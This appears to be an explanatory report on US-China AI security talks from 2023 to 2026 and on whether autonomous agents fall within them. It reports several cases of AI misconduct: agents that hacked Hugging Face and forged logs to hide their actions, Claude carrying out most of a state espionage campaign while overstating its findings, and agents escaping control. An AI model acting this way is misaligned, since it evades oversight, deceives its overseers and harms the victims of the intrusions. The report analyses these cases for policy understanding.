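# US-China talks on AI security and the place of autonomous agents in them, 2023 to December 2026

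## What the talks are about and how to tell what is on the agenda

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have held official talks about the dangers of AI since May 2024. By early December 2026 the talks had produced two written agreements, one to hold an AI Dialogue and one to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both came from a summit in Washington that September, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them together as one item. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed when they met in November that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the meeting included this. Nothing the two governments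 have published from the talks restricts how either may use autonomous AI agents against the other.

It is unclear whether agents are on the agenda at all, because the meetings are closed and the terms that emerge from them ("AI safety", "guardrails", "human control") are loose enough to cover very different things.

### Agents, chatbots and weapons

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and computers, without a person approving each step. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as an AI that, "with little to no human oversight", makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing work to other agents.

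A chatbot asked for trains that reach Lyon by noon on Friday lists them, and the traveller books one. An agent given the same request and a credit card number looks up the trains, compares prices, fills in the booking form and pays, trying another website if the first fails. The traveller finds out afterwards which train it booked. Both products may use the same AI model, but the agent has more tools and more permission. So a diplomatic text about "AI" or "models" may or may not cover agents, depending on how its readers interpret it. Many agents that work at once and exchange information form a swarm.

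An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition overlaps only partly with that of an agent. A sea mine that fires when it detects the engine noise of a certain kind of ship is an autonomous weapon, though it does no planning and could run on decades-old electronics. An agent that breaks into a ministry's network and copies its mail has to plan, but arms negotiators do not usually count it as an autonomous weapon. The two categories overlap when an agent steers armed drones. Military AI is broader than either, since it also includes software that sorts intelligence or schedules supplies. Breaking Defense, a US defence news site, reported in 2023 that the US government was promoting voluntary norms for all military AI, partly to fend off calls for a binding ban on "killer robots".

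### Four questions that reports run together

Before the November meeting, Bessent described the AI Dialogue's purpose. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarised it this way: the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents. The list is sensible but mixes at least four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

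The oldest is whether a machine may ever decide to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, both affirmed in 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words that MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Here "human control" really is an answer. The decision is rare and belongs to a handful of people, and either a person takes it or a machine does. (AI could still distort what that person sees on the warning screens, which the sentence does not address.)

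For autonomous weapons, the phrase leaves open how much a human must decide. A war involves thousands of decisions a day, and an officer may pick each target, approve targets that a machine has picked, or release a weapon over an area and watch what it does. A human is involved in all three cases. Bessent's account of the November understanding refers to "major military actions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

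A requirement of "human control" would do very little to limit cyberattacks carried out by agents. If an intelligence officer sends a swarm of agents into another country's power grid and they do what the officer wanted, they are under human control. The same is true of agents that a criminal gang uses to extort money from companies. A stricter reading would require a person to approve every step of an attack. That would rule out agents altogether, because agents by definition work without such approval, and no published text from the talks requires it.

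The two governments can more easily agree to keep AI models from nonstate attackers than to restrain their own use of them against each other. After the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as MacCarthy and Schonander report. Both governments can want that without giving up anything of their own. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* noted that neither country can easily call for restraint between the two states while both test what frontier models (the most capable models of their time) can do in offensive cyber operations. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which runs many US espionage campaigns, was trying out Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had accused Beijing of using the company's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage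 campaign against about 30 organisations.

China also has a defensive reason to talk about agents. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a fear in Beijing that US firms will develop strong cyber tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication. Lee adds that Beijing also sees agents as a chance to leap ahead, and so will probably push their development at the same time.

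The last of the four is about agents that act on nobody's instructions. Experts call this loss of control, but they define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to do so, and experts disagree about how likely this is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

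In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on models from the US company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and forged logs to hide what they had done, as Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Such an episode does not meet the strictest definition if the operators eventually stop it. Diplomats need a wider working definition because a channel for incidents is most useful while someone can still act on them. Under that definition, an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily stop.

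"Human control" is a goal for preventing runaway agents, but the term doesn't specify how to achieve it. A government can promise it sincerely and still see an agent escape from a company's test server without anyone having decided that it should. Testing before release and monitoring afterwards both help. Quickly notifying the other government also helps, because an intrusion looks much the same on the victim's network whether a foreign state ordered it or a company lost track of its software. This difficulty in distinguishing attacks from escapes is probably the best argument for a direct line between two governments that have no intention of giving up their own cyber operations.

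Xi uses the phrase in its broadest form. At the White House in September, he spoke of making sure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That could refer to all four questions or to none in particular. Readers therefore learn little from a headline about agreement on human control unless they know what the humans are supposed to control.

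### Who speaks for each side

The two presidents can settle things between themselves, but other people, mainly Bessent on the American side, prepare the meetings and explain them afterwards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the AI Dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations Bessent leads. His Treasury Department has a small staff for the job and little history in AI. The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary arrangements with the companies and cannot block a release. The State Department has an arms control bureau, and the White House has a science and technology office under Michael Kratsios.

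Bessent's Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade negotiations with the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the two have met to create the dialogue. Ding Xuexiang, a more senior vice premier, coordinates technology policy. Before the first AI talks of 2026, one of Chen's sources named Ding as a possible alternative to He Lifeng. The same source thought that Kratsios and China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, might attend.

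China's foreign ministry publishes the official accounts and represents the country in international AI talks, but it lacks the rank to direct the economic planners, the internet regulator, the security services or the People's Liberation Army (PLA), all of which have a stake in AI. Asia Society sees a version of this problem in both capitals and calls it the "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand the models and the people with power over them are often not the same.

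The gap is especially awkward when the subject is agents. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, so the agency has both the expertise and a direct interest in offensive operations. Asia Society doubts that the NSA is a logical participant in the first rounds, because it is primarily an intelligence organisation. The PLA also works through its own channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication in September, but placed it after the numbered list, apart from the item on AI. Treasury officials and a vice premier for trade can arrange for each side to warn the other, but it is much less clear that they could bargain over what the two cyber forces do with agents.

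### Readouts, fact sheets and unofficial dialogues

A readout is one government's published account of a meeting. A White House fact sheet is a list of results, usually with the president's achievements at the top. Neither is a treaty or a joint statement. Each government writes its own account and chooses what to leave out, so the differences between the American and Chinese accounts are often the most informative part.

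Some differences are only in wording. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, without meaning that the technology exceeds human ability. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced an "SI Dialogue", in a passage that The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This is the same body as the AI Dialogue in the Chinese text. Other differences are more substantive. Beijing presented the planned dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, but Washington had still not issued a matching statement when Asia Society wrote about it some weeks later.

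Scholars, former officials and executives also meet in unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, where they don't speak for their governments. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials join them in a private capacity. These meetings are not binding, but ideas spread through them. Chen reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track 2 dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts in 2026 about American proposals for the official talks. Both sides can therefore be familiar with a proposal before any official has raised it, and an outsider can easily mistake a Track 2 idea for an item on the official agenda.

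Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has complained that without a clear public agenda from China, the United States was left to shape many of the proposed items. This is why most of the known proposals are American, and China may well have made others in private.

### Five grades of evidence

Claims about the agenda therefore need sorting by how well they are supported. To use an invented example, a promise that neither country will use agents against hospital computers could become public with any of five grades of support, from the weakest to the strongest.

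1. Planned according to unnamed sources. A news agency quotes two people briefed on the preparations, who say that Washington wants to propose the hospital promise. Neither government confirms it.
2. Raised aloud according to an official. After the meeting the treasury secretary tells a television interviewer that the president brought up hospitals and that the other side agreed. There is now a name behind the claim, but no agreed wording, and the other side has not spoken.
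3. In one side's written account. The White House fact sheet contains a sentence on hospitals, and the Chinese readout has nothing about them. One government has committed itself to a form of words.
4. In both sides' written accounts. Both texts contain the promise, perhaps with small differences that will matter later, such as "hospitals" in one and "civilian medical facilities" in the other.
5. Carried out. Both governments have issued orders to their cyber forces, or have at least named the officials who will take the call when a hospital's network goes down.

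The first grade deserves the most suspicion, and good reporters acknowledge this. Chen's two sources expected the first AI talks of 2026 in mid-September but warned that the agenda and participants could still change. In the same article, a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October".

The fourth grade is weaker than it sounds. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons appeared in both governments' accounts, as the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai noted in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. But MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a formal agreement, and that each side already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and negotiated only when and where to say so. Matching texts show that both governments were willing to be seen holding a position, but not that either gave anything up.

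The fifth grade is easier to confirm for some kinds of promise than for others. A communication channel is easier to check because it either has people at both ends or does not, and someone will eventually use it. A promise not to attack hospitals is far harder to check from outside, because a year with no reported attacks could mean that both sides kept the promise, that neither had a reason to break it, or that nobody noticed an intrusion.

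## The first official talks, 2023 and 2024: military AI and nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi put AI on the official agenda when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, at what Chinese texts call the San Francisco summit. Most of the results concerned older issues. The two governments resumed cooperation against illicit drugs and reopened contacts between their militaries. On AI, they agreed only that officials would hold talks.

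Some people had expected much more from the summit. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, published in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, Patrick, Magnier and Wang had cited unnamed sources as saying that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's account of the summit includes such a pledge.

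The White House's known interest was narrower. Before the summit, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, described American aims similarly in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

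The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" next to a working group on narcotics, without mentioning risk or safety. The ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), which contains the foreign minister's list of results, puts the AI talks under global governance, together with climate change, and the renewed military contacts under a different heading.

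So the Americans had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, and the Chinese to discuss AI more generally. Biden told reporters after the summit that experts would meet on "risk and safety issues" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). At the summit, Xi objected to US export controls, which stop China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Companies need these chips to train frontier models. Shortly before the summit, the journalist Bill Bishop correctly predicted that Beijing would use any working group on AI "to complain about tech controls" (Semafor, *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*).

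### Geneva, May 2024

The talks took six months to arrange, and American officials played them down in advance. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), they told reporters that the subject was risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and that they wanted an exchange of views and no particular deliverables. An official quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* said Washington would not work with Beijing on frontier research or negotiate its own "technology protection policies". Asked whether nuclear weapons would take priority, the official declined to prejudge the discussion.

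China's foreign ministry said the agenda covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

The United States also had military aims, which its announcements barely mentioned. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Americans hoped to work out a "risk hierarchy" for military AI, a ranking of its uses by danger, and to compare how each side tests such systems. They also wanted China to commit to keeping humans involved in nuclear command and control. Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported that Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly in the same month that the United States had already made a "clear and strong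 commitment" of this kind and would welcome the same from China and Russia.

The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. Their team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces. This is surprising if the meeting was about military applications, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe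 it, and it limited what the delegations could have settled about weapons.

Four people who attended later told a reporter that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They said the Chinese side dismissed the American worry about runaway AI as academic and moved the conversation to export controls.

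Chhabra told a conference in June that the United States did not want "autonomous systems" anywhere near a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and that China had not agreed in Geneva to keep them out, The Washington Times reported. Chhabra still thought the meeting was worthwhile, partly because it gave the two governments a channel they could use "if and when that becomes useful and needed".

Afterwards each side published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive, repeated that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and recorded American concern over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". It did not specify the misuse, which could have been hacking, military uses, or the surveillance that Chhabra brought up at the June conference.

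The Chinese readout, translated in full by the technology policy site Geopolitechs, has more on principles. It says that AI should be people-centred and that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing it. China also protested against what the English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) calls US "restrictions and repression". The readout says both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks. There was no joint statement. Chhabra says the two sides discussed nuclear weapons, but neither readout mentions them, so the readouts are an incomplete record of the talks.

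### Why there was no second round

For a few months a second round looked likely. Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Beijing in late August 2024 and agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety. The Chinese promise of more talks was therefore firmer, which counts slightly against the idea that Beijing had no further use for them, though without a date it committed Beijing to little.

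Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them.

The talks lapsed because of the change of government, but the first round had already achieved little. Americans tend to blame the people China sent. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told reporters in 2026 that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States". According to Axios, she added that Beijing often sent foreign ministry representatives without technical knowledge of AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a gentler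 account of the mismatch between the delegations: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, and the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

The official lists of participants only partly support this. Yang's department handles relations with the United States, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting more as US-China diplomacy than as a technical exchange. But the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator also sent people. The lists omit their names, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were engineers or officials who handle foreign contacts. Hart's charge about gathering information is even harder to assess, because the Americans had billed the day as an exchange of views, and delegations to such meetings are expected to learn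 about the other side.

Chinese writers and officials blame the export controls. In May 2024, an article in China Daily, a state newspaper, named them as the first obstacle to cooperation on governing AI. It argued that the Biden administration was suppressing China's technological progress with "small yards with high fences", that AI was a key target, and that the controls would not loosen soon. (The phrase adapts Washington's name for its policy of strictly guarding a narrow set of technologies.) Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted experts blaming US "hegemony" the day after the Geneva talks. At the August meeting, Wang Yi urged Sullivan to end the suppression of China in trade, science and technology.

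The United States was asking China to discuss the dangers of very advanced AI while trying to stop China from building it. Beijing could easily see a proposal for shared limits as another attempt to restrict its AI development. Sullivan acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in 2026 that China would not let itself be brought into frameworks for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone, in remarks collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

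The American and Chinese explanations are compatible. If Beijing's main aim was relief from export controls, it made sense to send the diplomats who deal with Washington. Because the Americans had ruled out discussing the controls before the meeting, those diplomats had little to gain from a long discussion of runaway AI. Singer notes that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" trade, which would have eased the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer thinks the rejection was right, and it probably was if the chips mattered as much to military power as Washington believed, but it left the American side with little to offer.

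Neither explanation covers everything, however, because six months after Geneva, with the export controls still in force, the two presidents did agree on something.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In both governments' accounts, they recognized the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders "affirmed" this need in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and "stressed" it in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). This was China's first such statement, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

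The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system may still read satellite data, report incoming missiles, suggest targets or carry the order to the submarines, as long as a person gives the order. Press accounts often describe a broader agreement. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers such a complete ban unrealistic in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Sun wants the two countries to divide nuclear systems into individual steps and agree on a red line for each, which the Lima text does not do.

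It does exclude a machine that launches missiles by itself. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built something close to one, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which can fire long-range missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. Russia reportedly still uses it, according to the Washington Times.

The statement included no means of checking compliance, such as inspections, data exchange, or named officials to discuss doubts. Checking would be difficult even between friendlier governments. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that in older arms control each side could count missiles and warheads because they have detectable signatures. Algorithms can't be counted that way, and it is hard to find out everything a given algorithm does. Sun adds that nuclear forces are so sensitive that the two countries are unlikely to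 be open about them soon.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side gave anything up. If so, the lack of verification matters less. They are clearly right about the United States. Dean and Chhabra had both described human control as existing US policy months earlier, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

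The evidence on China is mixed. Chhabra had said in June that China did not accept the American position, and a reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to endorse similar language at a conference in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the change: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." In the later article Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing with the United States meant publicly differing from Russia.

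These accounts are consistent if China had no plan to automate a launch but did not want to say so at American request. In that case, the negotiation changed what Beijing was willing to endorse. There is no public sign that it changed how China runs its nuclear forces, or that China was about to do what the sentence forbids.

The presidents also discussed military AI more broadly. According to the American readout, they stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout omits this, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson issued a few hours later, has nearly the same sentence. The omission therefore didn't mean that Beijing had refused the wording. Neither version of the sentence defines "prudent" or mentions autonomous weapons, so each country's own rules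 for those weapons stayed as they were.

Sullivan called Lima a start, but had no assurance that the next administration would build on it.

### Agents and cyberattacks in these texts

Neither government's published accounts of Woodside, Geneva, the August meeting or Lima mention AI agents or cyberattacks carried out by AI.

Biden and Xi did discuss ordinary cyberattacks in Lima. Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese attacks on civilian critical infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence for the claim and that China was itself a target. But both countries' readouts treat cyberattacks and AI separately. The American one reports Biden's complaint two paragraphs below its passage on AI, and the Chinese one gives Xi's reply.

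The Americans raised runaway AI in Geneva. This was the subject closest to autonomous agents, because a runaway system acts on its own. The evidence that they raised it is weaker than the evidence for the nuclear sentence, since it comes from four unnamed participants speaking two years later. Sullivan supports their account on the record, but only in general terms, saying that the Chinese found American talk of "misalignment and loss of control" a bit abstract. The table grades the evidence for each main subject from 1 (unnamed sources) to 5 (carried out).

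| Subject | Where it appears | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' texts, Lima | 4 |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Both governments' texts, Lima | 4 |
| Cyberattacks, with no link to AI | Both governments' texts, Lima, as accusation and denial | 4, but no agreement |
| Misuse of AI by China, unspecified | US text only, Geneva | 3 |
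| Runaway AI | Unnamed participants in Geneva; Sullivan in general terms | Between 1 and 2 |
| Ban on AI in autonomous weapons | Unnamed sources before Woodside | 1, and no pledge followed |
| Cyberattacks run by AI | No published account | None |
| Autonomous agents | No published account | None |

Someone may still have mentioned agents in Geneva, but neither government reported it, and the state of the technology largely explains why. In May 2024 most people knew AI as a chatbot. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model the day before the Geneva meeting, and its spoken conversation feature drew the most attention. Developers had begun to connect such models to web browsers and code editors, but the resulting agents tended to fail after a few steps. Nobody had publicly documented an agent carrying out a large computer break-in, so a diplomat who wanted to discuss agents as a danger between states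 would have had to describe a hypothetical risk.

Nuclear command was an easier subject because officials on both sides already understood the danger of an accidental launch. The question of whether a machine may decide to launch nuclear weapons was also simple to state, though China took a year to answer it.

The technology cannot be the whole reason, though, because both delegations were looking at the same models. The Americans worried about where those models were heading. Sullivan thinks the Chinese cared more about using AI across their economy, so they found the extreme risks less relevant. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as they claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely. If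 he is right, the Chinese delegation may have called runaway AI theoretical partly because it had come to talk about chips.

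## January 2025 to April 2026: no official AI talks, and the first attacks run largely by agents

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours. At an AI summit in Paris a few weeks later, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint declaration, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts. By June the administration had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By December the international group of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name.

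An administration with these priorities had little reason to take up Biden's talks with China. The second round that Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed on never took place, though neither government seems to have cancelled it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a "two year freeze" in direct engagement on AI safety, which is right counting from Geneva, but the gap was eighteen months counting from the Lima statement.

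The two governments had little other contact. Working-level military talks in Shanghai in April 2025 were the first of Trump's second term, according to *Don't Blink*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. Asia Society gives a more ordinary reason why channels lapse: each new US administration replaces the bureaucracy's leaders, and the people who know the subject and their Chinese counterparts leave.

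Tarun Chhabra had led the American delegation in Geneva and defended the meeting as a useful channel. In December 2025, Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, argued to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Biden administration had not acted fast or decisively enough to extend the American lead in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra's main point was that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor Washington could control.

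### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. AI came up, but there is no sign that they discussed AI safety.

The only written record of Xi and Trump discussing AI in Busan is one sentence in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). Xi said there was "good potential" for cooperation on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, artificial intelligence and infectious diseases, and that the departments responsible should strengthen their exchanges. He mentioned no particular danger and did not propose reviving the Geneva talks. According to the readout, the two presidents agreed to cooperate more on the economy, trade, energy "and other fields", so China did not claim that Trump had accepted the suggestion about AI.

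The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the meeting does not mention AI. It lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and soybeans, and American ones on tariffs. Since it is a list of trade results, the presidents could have discussed AI without it being included. Trump's remarks to reporters suggest that the discussion was about computer chips. He said the two had talked about chip sales, and that China would speak to the chipmaker Nvidia about buying some (Fortune, 2025).

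Cooperation on AI in general reached grade 3 on the five-grade scale because it appears in one side's written account. AI safety and autonomous agents had no support at any grade.

Two US steps to loosen export controls offer a weak test of the Chinese argument that these controls were what stood in the way of AI talks. At Busan, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of the companies on its lists. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200, an advanced chip though not the company's best. No AI talks followed either step, which suggests that the controls were not the only obstacle and that Washington's lack of interest was another. The test is weak because the best chips stayed off limits. By May 2026 no H200 had reportedly reached China, which CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid,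 About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes to Beijing's own restrictions on buying them.

Since 2024, Washington had come to treat chips as something to trade. In Busan it traded them for rare earths and soybeans, among other things, and asked for nothing on AI safety in return.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Two weeks after Busan, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its account of a spying operation in which its own model had done most of the work. The company said it had detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said it spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation, banning accounts, warning victims and working with authorities it did not name. Some American officials may therefore have known about the operation when the presidents met in Busan.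 Neither government's account of the meeting mentions cyberattacks.

The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers deceived the model, Claude, about the purpose of the work. They ran several copies of it at once against several targets, using mostly ordinary, publicly available security software.

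Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the step from looking at a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of what to take. They did little else. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In an earlier case, which Anthropic found in June 2025, people directed the operation throughout.

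Anthropic inferred the division of labour from the pace, number and pattern of requests, so the percentage measures how much of the activity came from the model, not how important that activity was. The human operators' small share included choosing the targets and deciding what to steal, and the model could not have made either decision from the instructions it had.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

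China denied involvement the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know the details, called such accusations groundless, and added that China "opposes hacking activities" and fights them under its laws (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Xi had given Biden much the same answer in Lima a year earlier, when the complaint was about hacking without AI.

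Anthropic made its attribution hard for outsiders to check. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state but did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name the targets. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces of an intrusion that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported this complaint and harsher reactions, including Daniel Card's verdict that it was all a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that the attackers had got AI models to do what nobody else could.

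Others suspected a political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had taken the report seriously that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules that suit them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the exchange. Anthropic does have an interest here. It sells AI for cyber defence and has pushed for tighter chip controls on China. In September 2025, the month it found the campaign, it barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models anywhere in the world. These interests don't make the report false, but the case for Chinese state involvement depends on Anthropic's word.

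The claim about automation is better supported, because the sceptics who addressed it in detail gave accounts close to Anthropic's own. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the 90 per cent figure was hard to accept. She said the operation looked like "a hybrid model", in which the AI did the technical steps while people supervised the critical decisions, which is much the same arrangement Anthropic had described. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found the story plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought the individual attacks trivial but was alarmed by how far the AI had coordinated them.

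The dispute is mostly about a number and the word "autonomous". All accounts agree that Claude worked as an agent, with humans approving its work at a few important points. Because it did what its operators wanted throughout, a promise of human control would not have prohibited any part of this campaign.

There is little sign that the handful of break-ins carried out with an AI model affected relations between the governments. In December 2025 the Trump administration shelved plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a much larger Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks that may have exposed the data of nearly everyone in the country. CSIS reports that officials feared sanctions would damage the trade deal. They were unlikely to risk the deal over the smaller AI break-ins.

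### Mythos changes the discussion

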